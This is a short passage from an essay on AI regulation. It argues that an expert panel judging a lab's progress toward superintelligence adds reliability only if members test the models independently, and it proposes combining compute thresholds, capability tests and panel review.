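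Adding members to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five experts has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five rely on the same misleading evidence from the lab, the majority will be no more reliable than one of them. Panel members would therefore need to test the lab's internal models themselves and choose their own tasks.

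A regulator could combine methods, using compute to decide which training runs to inspect, capability tests to decide which models need stronger safeguards, and a panel to settle disputed results. The lab would then no longer decide for itself how close it is to superintelligence, though its estimate would still be one piece of evidence.
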